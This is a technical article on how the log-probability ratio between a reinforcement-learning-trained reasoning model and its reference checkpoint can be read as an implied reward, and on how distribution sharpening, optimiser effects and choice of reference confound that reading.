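# Separating distribution sharpening from task reward in the log-ratio of reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning

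## How a reward is read from two checkpoints, and how sharpening imitates one

A large language model gives a probability to every text that could follow a prompt. Training changes those probabilities, and anyone who holds two saved copies of the model (checkpoints), one from before a stage of training and one from after, can compute the change for any particular text. Let x be a prompt and y a response to it. The reference model, π_ref, is the checkpoint from which the stage started. It may be a base model, trained only to predict text, or one that developers have already fine-tuned on worked examples. The RL model, π_RL, is the checkpoint that came out of a stage of reinforcement learning. The log-ratio of the response is

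log π_RL(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x),

which is positive if training made the response more likely and negative if training made it less likely.

Under certain conditions, the log-ratio between the two checkpoints equals the reward that the training maximised, apart from a scale and a constant. Several papers use this result. *IR³* (2026) trains a separate reward network to account for the ratio between an aligned model and its baseline, in order to detect reward hacking, meaning behaviour that scores well without doing what the designers wanted. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the log-ratio to score the individual steps of AI agents. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train a second, stronger model.

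The log-ratio of a reasoning model may reflect sharpening rather than task reward. In sharpening, training moves probability toward responses that were already likely under the reference model, whether or not they are correct. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) describes growing evidence that this is the main effect of reinforcement learning on reasoning models. The log-ratio of a sharpened model also has the form of a reward.

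### The model, the reward and the penalty

A model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt x and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response y is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-likelihood is the sum of their logarithms. Logarithms are practical because the products are tiny. A response of 1,000 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a log-likelihood of about −105 nats (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm). The base log-likelihood of a response is its log-likelihood under the reference model, log π_ref(y|x).

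Researchers in reinforcement learning call the model a policy and measure its uncertainty by its policy entropy. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) gives the usual definition, which is the entropy of the next-token distribution, −Σ p·log p, averaged over the positions of a sampled response and over many prompts and responses. A model that gives nearly all the probability to one token at every position has a policy entropy close to zero. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes entropy collapse as a substantial fall in policy entropy during training to a markedly low level, with the probability concentrated on a few tokens.

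The models here are trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. Earlier work trained chat models on scores from a second network, which was itself trained on human preferences. RLVR replaces that network with a program that checks the answer. For a mathematics problem, the model puts its final answer in a set format, and the program gives a reward of 1 if the answer matches the known solution and 0 otherwise.

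The best-known algorithm for this is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question, the model samples a group of responses, 16 of them in the training that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If correct responses receive a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct, the average is 0.25, so a correct response has an advantage of about +1.73 and a wrong one about −0.58. The update then raises the probability of the tokens in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative advantage. Clipping limits how much an update can improve the training objective by moving away from the model that drew the samples. If the responses in a group are all correct or all wrong, there are no reward differences to learn from.

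GRPO's objective also penalizes the model for moving away from the reference model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of the log-ratio, log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), over responses sampled from the model being trained. Each nat of KL divergence therefore lowers the objective by β.

### From the optimum back to the reward

Put together, KL-regularised reinforcement learning looks for the policy π that maximises

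average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The solution takes a few lines, which *BASIS* (2026) sets out. Fix one prompt and treat the probabilities of its possible responses as free numbers that must sum to 1. Add a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint and differentiate with respect to the probability of one response y. At the maximum,

r(x,y) − β·(log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + 1) + λ = 0.

Everything in this equation apart from r and the two probabilities is the same for every response to the prompt. Solving for π(y|x) and choosing λ so that the probabilities sum to 1 gives

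π_RL(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) over all responses. The objective is concave, so this stationary point is the global maximum. Taking logarithms and rearranging,

log π_RL(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) = r(x,y)/β − log Z(x).

The left side is the log-ratio, and the right side is the reward divided by β, minus a number that depends on the prompt but not on the response. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) made this inversion well known in *Direct Preference Optimization*, where they used it to fit a policy to human preferences without a separate reward model. Feng and colleagues instead start with two finished checkpoints and read the reward from them.

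With a correctness reward, the formula simplifies. Let p be the share of the reference model's responses to a prompt that are correct. Then Z = 1 − p + p·exp(1/β), every correct response has the log-ratio 1/β − log Z, and every wrong one has −log Z. These two values differ by 1/β on every prompt, and the first is never negative while the second is never positive. Since all correct responses to a prompt have the same log-ratio, their odds relative to each other are the same as under the reference model. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes RLVR at this optimum as a filter: as β approaches zero, the RL model approaches the reference model restricted to responses that the checker accepts, in their original proportions.

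An ideal filter does not sharpen the distribution over correct answers. Real training departs from this ideal because of how the updates work.

### What the reading assumes

The derivation needs a KL penalty, but much current training omits it. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) lists several recipes that set β to zero, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual argument that the penalty is too conservative for long chains of reasoning. The formula divides by β, so it is undefined when β = 0. The objective also no longer determines the log-ratio, because any policy that gives all its probability to correct responses is optimal, however it divides that probability among them.

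Oh and colleagues argue that clipping keeps the KL divergence from the reference small because it keeps every token's probability within a small factor of the reference's. This argument seems weak for long training runs, because GRPO clips relative to the model that generated the current batch. That model changes during training, so thousands of small permitted steps can add up to a large one. The factor is also not always small: *DeepSeek-R1* reports a clip setting of 10 for its first RL stage, which lets a token's probability grow elevenfold before the clip acts. Even a small divergence would not show that the policy has the exponential form.

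*Wrong the Same Way* gives a better defence. Suppose each update multiplies the probability of a response by a factor that depends only on its reward, then renormalises. The odds between responses of equal reward then stay the same at every step, with or without a penalty and long before training reaches any optimum. The log-ratio is therefore still a function of the reward, minus a constant for the prompt. This holds for an idealised learner that can adjust each response separately, which a neural network cannot do.

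The formula also describes the end point of training, which the published coefficients suggest nobody reaches. *DeepSeekMath* used β = 0.04. With a reward of 0 or 1, that implies a log-ratio gap of 25 nats between correct and wrong responses, a relative change in probability of about 70 billion to one. *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001, which implies a gap of 1,000 nats. These figures are rough because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, but any such gap would nearly eliminate wrong answers on every training prompt that the reference model could occasionally solve. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that GRPO and its relatives optimise surrogates that only approximate the KL-regularised objective.

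The formula requires the reference model used in the penalty, which may not be the model that a developer releases as the "base". In training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of DeepSeek-R1 made by reinforcement learning alone, the developers replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, over 10,400 steps. If each of those 26 stretches had reached its optimum, their log-ratios would add up to 26·r/β minus a constant, which has the same form but an effective β 26 times smaller than the stated one. The log-ratio between the base model and DeepSeek-R1 itself is harder to interpret, because it combines the effects of reinforcement learning, the supervised fine-tuning that alternated with it, and later rewards for helpfulness, harmlessness and keeping to one language. Even DeepSeek-R1-Zero had a format reward, weighted equally with accuracy, for putting its reasoning inside the designated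 tags, so a perfect reconstruction of its reward would give the sum of the two.

When a model acts as an agent, a tool or a user may write part of the text, which makes the outcome of an action partly random. Oh and colleagues show that the summed log-ratio then no longer equals the reward. Instead, the log-ratio at each token equals the optimal advantage, which is how much better the token is than the policy's average choice at that point. This does not affect a model that solves a mathematics problem in a single response without tools.

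### What it can never give

Even if all of these conditions hold, two quantities cannot be recovered from the pair of checkpoints. One is the scale. The log-ratio contains r/β, and Feng and colleagues point out that the checkpoints determine neither the size of the reward nor β. Doubling both gives the same RL model.

The log-ratio also differs from the reward by log Z(x), which is constant for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards whose difference depends only on the prompt lead to the same optimal policy, so no amount of data from that policy can distinguish them. The log-ratio therefore ranks responses to the same prompt but cannot be compared safely across prompts. For example, with β = 1 and a reward of 1 for a correct response, a correct response has a log-ratio of 0.07 on a prompt that the reference model solves 90% of the time, but 0.84 on one that it solves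 10% of the time.

Any two models that give every response a nonzero probability imply a reward, however the second came from the first. If we define the reward as β times their log-ratio, Z(x) equals 1 and the second model is exactly the optimum of KL-regularised training from the first. The inversion therefore always returns a reward, even for a model that was fine-tuned on poetry or damaged by rounding its weights. The existence of an implied reward is thus no evidence about which reward the training used, and we still need to determine what the implied reward favours.

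### The power distribution

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, define sharpening as any process that tilts a model toward responses with a high self-reward, a measure of certainty computed from the model alone. Their main example of a self-reward is the model's own log-likelihood. To measure sharpening one needs a specific family of sharpened models, and the usual choice is the power distribution, which Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed as a target for reasoning tasks. It raises the probability of every whole response to an exponent α and renormalises:

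π_α(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)^α / Z_α(x),

where Z_α(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x)^α over all responses. At α = 1 nothing changes. At α = 2, a response that was three times as likely as another becomes nine times as likely. Values below 1 flatten the distribution.

Karan and Du prove that this differs from low-temperature sampling, which applies an exponent to each next-token distribution separately. Suppose, in an example similar to theirs, that one possible response starts with token A and has probability 0.4, while three start with token B and have probability 0.2 each. With an exponent of 2, low-temperature sampling compares 0.4² with 0.6² and picks A 31% of the time, down from 40%. The power distribution, which applies the exponent to whole responses, compares 0.4² with three times 0.2² and picks A 57% of the time. Sharpening whole responses therefore favours tokens that lead to one very likely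 continuation over tokens that lead to many less likely ones.

The log-ratio of the power distribution follows directly from its definition:

log π_α(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) = (α − 1)·log π_ref(y|x) − log Z_α(x).

The formula for the sharpened distribution has exactly the same form as the formula for the trained optimum, with (α − 1)·log π_ref(y|x) in place of r(x,y)/β. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, use the reference model's log-likelihood as the reward in the KL-regularised objective and obtain the power distribution with α = 1 + 1/β as the unique optimum. With β = 1, this training squares the reference distribution, and with β = 1/3 it raises it to the fourth power. Talwar and colleagues give the same result for an arbitrary β, with the reward β(α − 1)·log π_ref producing the exponent α.

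Applying the inversion to a sharpened model is therefore mathematically valid, but the reward it recovers is simply higher for responses that were more likely under the base model.

### One prompt, four responses

Sharpening can easily be mistaken for a reward for correctness, as a small example shows. Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, two of them correct, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. Squaring these gives 0.25, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.01, which we renormalise by dividing by their sum, 0.34.

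| Response | Correct? | Reference probability | Probability after sharpening (α = 2) | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.5 | 0.735 | +0.39 |
| B | yes | 0.2 | 0.118 | −0.53 |
| C | no | 0.2 | 0.118 | −0.53 |
| D | no | 0.1 | 0.029 | −1.22 |

Accuracy rises from 70% to 85%, and the entropy over the four responses falls from 1.22 to 0.83 nats. The mean log-ratio is −0.07 for the correct responses and −0.88 for the wrong ones, a gap of about 0.8. The procedure used no checker and did not depend on which responses were correct, but an observer who had only these summaries could reasonably conclude that training had rewarded correct answers, with a β of a little over 1.

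The individual rows do reveal the sharpening. B is correct but has lost probability, which cannot happen at the optimum for a correctness reward. The odds of A against B have risen from 2.5 to 6.25, whereas a filter would have left them unchanged. B and C have the same log-ratio because they started with the same probability, even though B is correct and C is wrong.

Under pure sharpening, the log-ratio is (α − 1) times the base log-likelihood plus a constant, so the gap of 0.8 between correct and wrong responses is (α − 1) times the gap in their base log-likelihoods. The base log-likelihoods also determine how accuracy changes. Tomihari and Sato prove that, as α grows, the average of any reward under the power distribution changes at a rate equal to the covariance between that reward and the base log-likelihood. In the example, the covariance at α = 1 is 0.19, so accuracy starts to climb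 at 19 points per unit of α, and the climb slows as probability concentrates on A. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyses the binary case using the self-reward gap, which is positive when correct responses have the higher log-likelihood on average. Sharpening helps when this gap is positive and hurts when it is negative. If the labels in the table were swapped, so that C and D were correct, the same squaring would lower accuracy from 30% to 15%, and the log-ratio would look like a reward for mistakes.

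On real mathematics problems, correct solutions often have higher likelihoods than incorrect ones. Huang and colleagues found a noticeable difference in log-likelihood when they sampled solutions to the MATH benchmark from the small model Phi-3.5-mini. Tomihari and Sato measured the effect on accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using a 500-problem subset of MATH. Ordinary sampling got 50.8% right, while a sampler aimed at the power distribution with α = 4 got 71.4%, with no training and no checker. As a control, they ran the same sampler on a network with random weights, whose likelihoods have nothing to do with mathematics. The average log-likelihood of its output rose, but its accuracy stayed at zero. The 20-point gain should not be credited to the exponent 4 precisely, since Talwar and colleagues found that samplers of this type do not converge to the power distribution with realistic amounts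 of compute and behave more like a search for likely text. This hardly matters for the log-ratio, because a preference for likely text is enough to be mistaken for a task reward.

Nothing forces a trained model to be purely one thing or the other. Mittal and colleagues write down an optimum that contains both, by training on the task reward with the KL penalty measured from the power distribution instead of from the reference model. The result is proportional to π_ref(y|x)^α · exp(r(x,y)/β), and its log-ratio is

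(α − 1)·log π_ref(y|x) + r(x,y)/β − a constant for the prompt.

In the table, a task reward of this kind would lift B above C by exactly 1/β, however large α was. The average gap between correct and wrong responses would include both the reward and sharpening terms, so we could not determine each term's contribution from that average alone.

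## Why training on correct answers also sharpens

In RLVR, every correct response to a prompt earns the same reward, whatever its probability under the reference model, so all correct responses have the same log-ratio at the KL-regularised optimum. Training usually stops well short of that optimum, and ordinary gradient steps along the way increase the odds of likely correct answers relative to unlikely ones, even though the objective contains no term for sharpening.

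### The gradient for one prompt

Take one prompt and a model that has a separate adjustable score (a logit) z_y for each possible response y. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, π(y) = exp(z_y) / Σ exp(z). Let V be the mean reward, which for a correctness reward is simply the accuracy. Raising z_y a little raises π(y) at the rate π(y)(1 − π(y)) and lowers the probability of each other response y′ at the rate π(y)π(y′). Adding up the effects on V gives the exact gradient:

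∂V/∂z_y = π(y) · (r(y) − V).

A step of size η moves each logit by η times this amount. The logits of correct responses rise by η·π(y)·(1 − V), so the log-odds of a likelier correct response y₁ against a less likely one y₂ grow by η·(1 − V)·(π(y₁) − π(y₂)). The logits of wrong responses fall by η·π(y)·V, so the likelier of two wrong responses falls faster and their odds move toward even. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove the corresponding result for GRPO in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, showing that the expected drift toward the likelier correct answer is proportional to the gap in probability, so it speeds up as the gap widens.

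The factor π(y) appears because the ordinary gradient measures step size by the change in logits. The natural gradient measures it by the change in the distribution, which cancels the factor, so each response's logit changes by η·(r(y) − V). This change is the same for all correct responses and the same for all wrong ones, so the odds within each group stay as they were under the reference model. A model trained this way is the idealised learner in *Wrong the Same Way*.

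We can compute the difference by hand for a prompt with four responses. With very small steps, the ordinary gradient lowers exp(−z) at the same rate for every correct response and raises it at the same rate for every wrong one, which determines the whole path. The table compares the two methods when each reaches 95% accuracy, starting from 70%.

| Response | Correct? | Reference probability | Ordinary gradient: probability (log-ratio) | Natural gradient: probability (log-ratio) |
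|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.5 | 0.831 (+0.51) | 0.679 (+0.31) |
| B | yes | 0.2 | 0.119 (−0.52) | 0.271 (+0.31) |
| C | no | 0.2 | 0.029 (−1.95) | 0.033 (−1.79) |
| D | no | 0.1 | 0.021 (−1.55) | 0.017 (−1.79) |

Both columns come from the same reward and end at the same accuracy. Under the natural gradient, the log-ratio depends only on correctness. Under the ordinary gradient, B has lost probability although it is correct, and the odds of A against B have risen from 2.5 to 7. The correct responses alone imply a sharpening exponent of about 2.1, while the wrong responses alone imply about 0.4, which is flattening. No single power distribution fits both, so the effect of the optimiser's path on the log-ratio differs from that of true sharpening, at least in a model this simple.

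A KL penalty restores the original odds only if training runs to convergence. Its gradient is zero when the model still equals the reference, so the first steps follow the unpenalised path, and a run that stops early is still distorted. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) study REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, in a setting with several equally good actions and one bad one. They prove that if the penalised process converges, the good actions keep their initial proportions.

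### Training without a KL penalty

Many recipes drop the KL penalty. Every division of probability among correct responses is then optimal, as Lochab and colleagues also prove, so even at convergence any difference in log-ratio between two correct responses comes from the optimiser, the sampling and the stopping point.

Dang and colleagues show that without the penalty, and with a small enough step size, both REINFORCE and a simplified GRPO eventually choose a single good action with probability 1. This happens even if the good actions start out equally likely, because one of them will turn up slightly more often in the samples by chance, and training then increases its lead. Lochab and colleagues observed this in a small simulated task with three correct outputs, where GRPO started from a uniform policy and collapsed onto an arbitrary one of the three. Two runs with different random seeds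 could therefore earn the same task reward but favor different correct responses, so that one response has the higher log-ratio in the first run and the other has it in the second.

Real training runs stop before this limit. The term that raises the probability of correct responses contains the factor 1 − V, so it shrinks as accuracy on a prompt approaches 100%, and GRPO gets no signal from a group in which every response is correct. On prompts that the model learns quickly, its probabilities may therefore stop changing while it still produces several different correct responses.

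Lochab and colleagues also provide evidence from full-size training that accuracy does not determine how a model divides probability among correct responses. They added a penalty to GRPO that pulls the model toward equal probabilities among correct responses, and trained both versions on 10,000 competition problems with no KL term. For Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks was 34.05% with GRPO and 33.94% with the new penalty. Pass@64, the share of problems that at least one of 64 sampled responses solves, rose from 68.37% to 73.19%. The two models therefore distribute their probability quite differently despite almost equal accuracy. On the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, however, the penalty lowered accuracy by about two points.

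### What a small group of samples misses

The argument so far relies on exact gradients. In practice, an algorithm samples perhaps 8 to 32 responses to a prompt at a time, and a correct response that is not in that group receives no reward.

In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (ICML 2026), Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) analyse this with a simplified version of training. They draw samples from the base model once, set the estimated reward to 1 for the correct responses found and to 0 for everything else, and then solve the KL-regularised problem exactly. A correct response that was never drawn therefore ends up with the same log-ratio as a wrong one. The authors prove that, of two correct responses, the one with the higher base probability is at least as likely to gain from training, which they call selection bias. For example, in 16 draws, a response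 with probability 20% turns up at least once 97% of the time, and one with probability 1% only 15% of the time.

Their second result, reinforcement bias, applies when the draws include every correct response. Each correct response then gains probability in proportion to its base probability. Gai and colleagues call this sharpening too, but it does not show up as sharpening in the log-ratio. If every correct response gains 40% of its base probability, they all have the same log-ratio and their odds relative to one another stay the same. They also write that training flattens the distribution over wrong responses. This is true of the ordinary gradient path but not of their exact solution, where wrong responses keep their relative odds. So only selection bias makes the log-ratio depend on base likelihood.

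Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse*, work out the same problem for a single training batch. They group responses into modes, each a distinct way of solving the problem, and find the policy that would be optimal for one batch of G samples. If mode i appears N_i times and has advantage A_i, its log-ratio under that policy is

N_i·A_i / (βG) − log Z′,

where Z′ is the normalising constant. Since N_i/G is on average the mode's own probability, the log-ratio of a correct mode again depends on how likely it was. Modes absent from the batch have N_i = 0, and their log-ratio is −log Z′ whether they are correct or not. Fan and colleagues prove that Z′ exceeds 1 whenever every correct mode in the batch was likelier than every wrong mode in it. Missed correct answers therefore lose probability mainly on prompts that the model already handles well. A single gradient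 step moves only part of the way to this policy, but over many batches the losses add up. Once a response's probability is far below 1/G, it hardly ever appears in a group, and training has little chance to bring it back.

Fan and colleagues call it over-sharpening when any correct mode loses probability, and they attribute it to finite batches. The four-response table suggests that finite batches are not the only cause, because B loses probability there even with exact gradients, which involve no sampling. Their guarantee for unlimited samples applies only to the optimum, not to the training steps that lead to it.

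### Rank bias in theorem proving

In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) report the most direct measurement of this effect in a trained language model. They used GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.02 to train DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a model that writes proofs in the formal language Lean. In a single pass through the data, the model attempted each of 9,600 theorems 32 times, and the Lean checker determined which proofs were valid. Training clearly increased the share of theorems the model could prove when given up to about 16 attempts at each. With several hundred attempts, the trained model proved fewer theorems than the original model.

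To find out why, He and colleagues computed the probability of each proof sampled for the first 800 theorems, before and after training. They ranked the 32 attempts at each theorem by initial probability and measured how often training made a valid proof at each rank more likely, meaning that its log-ratio was positive. Valid proofs near the top of the ranking usually became more likely, while those near the bottom almost never did. They call this rank bias. They used ranks and signs because the raw probability ratios varied greatly and contained extreme outliers, which matters for anyone who plans to average log-ratios.

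Selection bias cannot explain this result, because every proof in the analysis had appeared in a training group. He et al. point out that the GRPO objective does not favour likely proofs either, and they suspect that the optimiser causes the effect. Later updates on other theorems may also contribute. Each batch held 16 theorems, so the first 800 theorems took up roughly the first 50 of 600 batches, and most of the change in the probability of their proofs probably came after those batches.

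Their remedy, the unlikeliness reward, replaces the reward of 1 for a valid proof with

1 − 0.25 · (G − rank)/G,

where G is the group size and rank 0 is the likeliest attempt. The likeliest attempt, if valid, earns 0.75 and the least likely about 0.99. A second remedy is to take more gradient steps on each batch. The first steps push likely proofs up to the clipping limit, and the later ones then act on the rare proofs that have not reached it.

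| Training method | Theorems solved during training (of 9,600) |
|---|---|
| No training | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 7,860 |
| GRPO, two steps per batch | 8,008 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward, two steps per batch | 8,065 |

The last three runs also used a KL coefficient of 0.10 instead of 0.02, so He et al. ran a control with only the higher coefficient to isolate its effect. This stopped the decline at large numbers of attempts but brought no substantial gain over the original model, and rare valid proofs still seldom became more likely. With the unlikeliness reward and two steps per batch, rare proofs instead gained probability more often than common ones. Runs with the same checker and nearly the same accuracy can therefore have a log-ratio that rises or falls with base likelihood, depending on the training recipe.

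These proofs were short, at most 512 tokens, and long chains of reasoning may behave differently, as He and colleagues caution. Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, argue in a blog post that RL with a 0/1 reward mostly sharpens when responses are limited to below about 8,000 tokens and the training problems are narrow. They argue that when responses can be longer, training can reward a model for chaining skills it already has, such as attempting, checking and revising, into long responses that the base model would rarely produce. If they are right, base likelihood should affect the log-ratio less in models trained that way.

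### Updates that spill over between prompts

A language model computes the probabilities of all its responses from shared parameters, rather than from a separate logit for each response, so an update on one prompt changes the probabilities on others. Fan and colleagues call this semantic coupling. Under simplifying assumptions about how gradients align, they show that a mode reinforced on one prompt can also gain at the expense of other correct modes on a related prompt, even if the model is never trained on that prompt.

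A small classifier with four labels (Cat, Dog, Persian and Siamese) illustrates the effect. It was trained only on Persian inputs, with both "Cat" and "Persian" counted as correct. In every run it collapsed onto one of these two labels, and early sampling noise determined which. Larger groups delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. Momentum and AdamW, the adaptive optimiser that is standard for language models, typically made it worse because they carry the effects of early noise into later steps. Accuracy also fell on Siamese inputs, which the classifier never saw in training, and it fell faster the more similar they were to the Persian inputs.

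This toy example doesn't show how large the effect is in a model with billions of parameters. Fan and colleagues also trained Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters with a correction that gives more weight to correct responses on hard prompts. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the correction raised average pass@8 over six benchmarks to 78.81%, from 76.42% with GRPO. That fits their account, but giving hard problems more weight could help for other reasons.

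Because of spillover, the log-ratio on prompts outside the training set also partly reflects the optimiser's effect. A control run with the same optimiser, but with random rewards in place of the task reward, can reveal some of this effect.

### Entropy collapse and the covariance account

The most visible symptom of concentration is the fall in policy entropy. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, followed it in 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and a KL coefficient of zero. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. A simple curve described the relation between the two:

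R = −a·exp(H) + b,

where R is accuracy on validation problems, H is policy entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and dataset. At zero entropy the curve gives a ceiling of b − a. For Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted final accuracy, 200 steps later, with an average error of 0.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.9 in coding.

Their explanation starts from the softmax. For a small change Δz in the logits, the change in entropy is approximately

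ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π, Δz),

where the covariance is over responses drawn from the model. Under the natural gradient, Δz is proportional to the advantage, so entropy falls when likely responses tend to be the correct ones. Under the ordinary gradient, Δz is proportional to π times the advantage. Cui and colleagues tracked this second covariance while training Qwen2.5-7B. It stayed positive throughout, and its curve resembled that of the entropy loss.

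The natural-gradient version contains the covariance between correctness and log-likelihood, which also determines whether sharpening raises accuracy. When this covariance is positive, sharpening and rewarding correct answers both raise accuracy and lower entropy.

Later measurements do not support the covariance as an explanation of how entropy changes at each step. In *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the covariance estimate on three models and found rank correlations with the true entropy change of 0.04 to 0.08. They attribute these low correlations to the assumption that entropy is uniform across the prompts in a batch, which rarely holds. Their own estimate, which accounts for clipping and the entropy at each position, had correlations of 0.61 to 0.72. These results may be compatible with the similar curves that Cui and colleagues saw,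 since two quantities that both decline over a run can have similar curves without matching from one step to the next.

The evidence for the qualitative idea is stronger. Hao and colleagues found that training only on correct responses made entropy collapse quickly, while training only on wrong ones kept it high. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* identifies tokens with positive advantages, which come from correct responses, as the main cause of the collapse. These results are expected because the softmax gradient concentrates probability among correct responses and evens it out among wrong ones.

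Models do not always lose entropy as they gain accuracy either, and Cui and colleagues say the relationship may not be universal. *Revisiting Entropy* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a bonus that held entropy near its starting value. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems kept rising and passed the accuracy of the run without the bonus. In the same setup, raising GRPO's upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 alone made entropy rise instead of fall, with the reward unchanged. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a 7B model trained with one algorithm fell close to zero entropy early in training and still scored 71.0% on MATH500, against 77.2% for the best method.

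### What a fall in entropy reveals about the log-ratio

An exact identity connects entropy to the log-ratio. For whole responses to one prompt, the fall in entropy from the reference model to the RL model equals

KL(π_RL ‖ π_ref) + (mean base log-likelihood of RL samples − mean base log-likelihood of reference samples).

The first term is the average log-ratio over the RL model's own samples. The second is how far those samples have moved toward text that is likely under the reference model. If entropy falls by more than the KL divergence, the RL model has therefore moved toward likelier text on average, but this does not show whether it did so because the text was likely or because it was correct.

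In the four-response prompt, entropy alone barely distinguishes pure sharpening from a pure task reward. Squaring the reference distribution, which ignores correctness, lowers entropy from 1.22 to 0.83 nats. The natural gradient, which preserves the odds among correct answers, lowers it to 0.80 nats at 95% accuracy. The ordinary gradient lowers it to 0.59 nats at the same accuracy, and the further drop comes from A's growing lead over B.

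Published entropy curves are harder still to interpret, because they show an average per token. The entropy of a whole response is roughly that average multiplied by the response's length, and RL often makes responses longer. If the average falls from 0.3 to 0.1 nats while responses grow from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, entropy per response rises from about 300 to about 400 nats. A plot of policy entropy would show a collapse even though the distribution over whole responses had spread out.

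## Choosing the checkpoints, the responses and the unit of measurement

Entropy per token and entropy per response can move in opposite directions during the same training run. The log-ratio similarly depends on whether we score tokens or whole responses, as well as on which checkpoint we use as the reference and which responses we score. A poor choice can make sharpening look like flattening or like a task reward.

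### The reference checkpoint

The best reference is the checkpoint immediately before the RL stage. Many developers first put a base model through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on worked solutions and only then apply RL. With the base model as the reference, the log-ratio of such a model is the sum of two changes:

log π_RL − log π_base = (log π_RL − log π_SFT) + (log π_SFT − log π_base).

Only the first bracket can contain the reward from RL, and the second may well be larger. *SRFT* (2025) compares SFT and RL on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. SFT changed token probabilities throughout the response, while RL changed the probabilities of a small subset of tokens and left most of the others almost unchanged.

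The two changes can also go in opposite directions. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues, 2025) sampled 256 responses per problem from models at each stage, split them into sentences, grouped similar sentences into steps, and ranked the steps by how often the responses visited them. Visits fell off with rank about 2.5 times as fast after RL, but only about a third as fast after SFT, so RL concentrated the reasoning on fewer steps and SFT spread it out. These are visit counts, not response probabilities, and longer responses may account for some of the spread. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct measurement in chess-playing models, with a fitted exponent of 0.57 from pretraining to SFT and 1.35 from SFT to the end of RL. Successive exponents multiply, so if both fits were exact, the exponent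 for the whole pipeline would be 0.77. A comparison of only the first and last checkpoints would therefore show that training flattened the model, and would miss the sharpening during RL.

SFT does not always flatten the distribution, so one cannot correct for this by assuming that it does. *SRFT* describes SFT as sharpening, because each update raises the probability of the target token and lowers that of every other token. Overall, SFT presumably spreads probability out when the solutions are varied and come from a different model, and concentrates it when they are a narrow set. Tomihari and Sato fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions from its own power sampler, and the average log-likelihood of its responses under the base model rose from −0.32 to −0.09 nats per token.

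If the model's accuracy has risen and its samples have become more alike, a fitted exponent below 1 is a warning sign that the reference is wrong. So is a large log-ratio on nearly every token, including routine phrasing. For public models, the documentation usually identifies the right reference. The table lists it for the RL models that Matsutani and colleagues studied. The "Distill" models are Qwen models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on responses from DeepSeek-R1.

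| RL model | Checkpoint before RL | Earlier checkpoint to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | none |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | none |
| Qwen-2.5-14B-SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-14B | none |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
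| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B |

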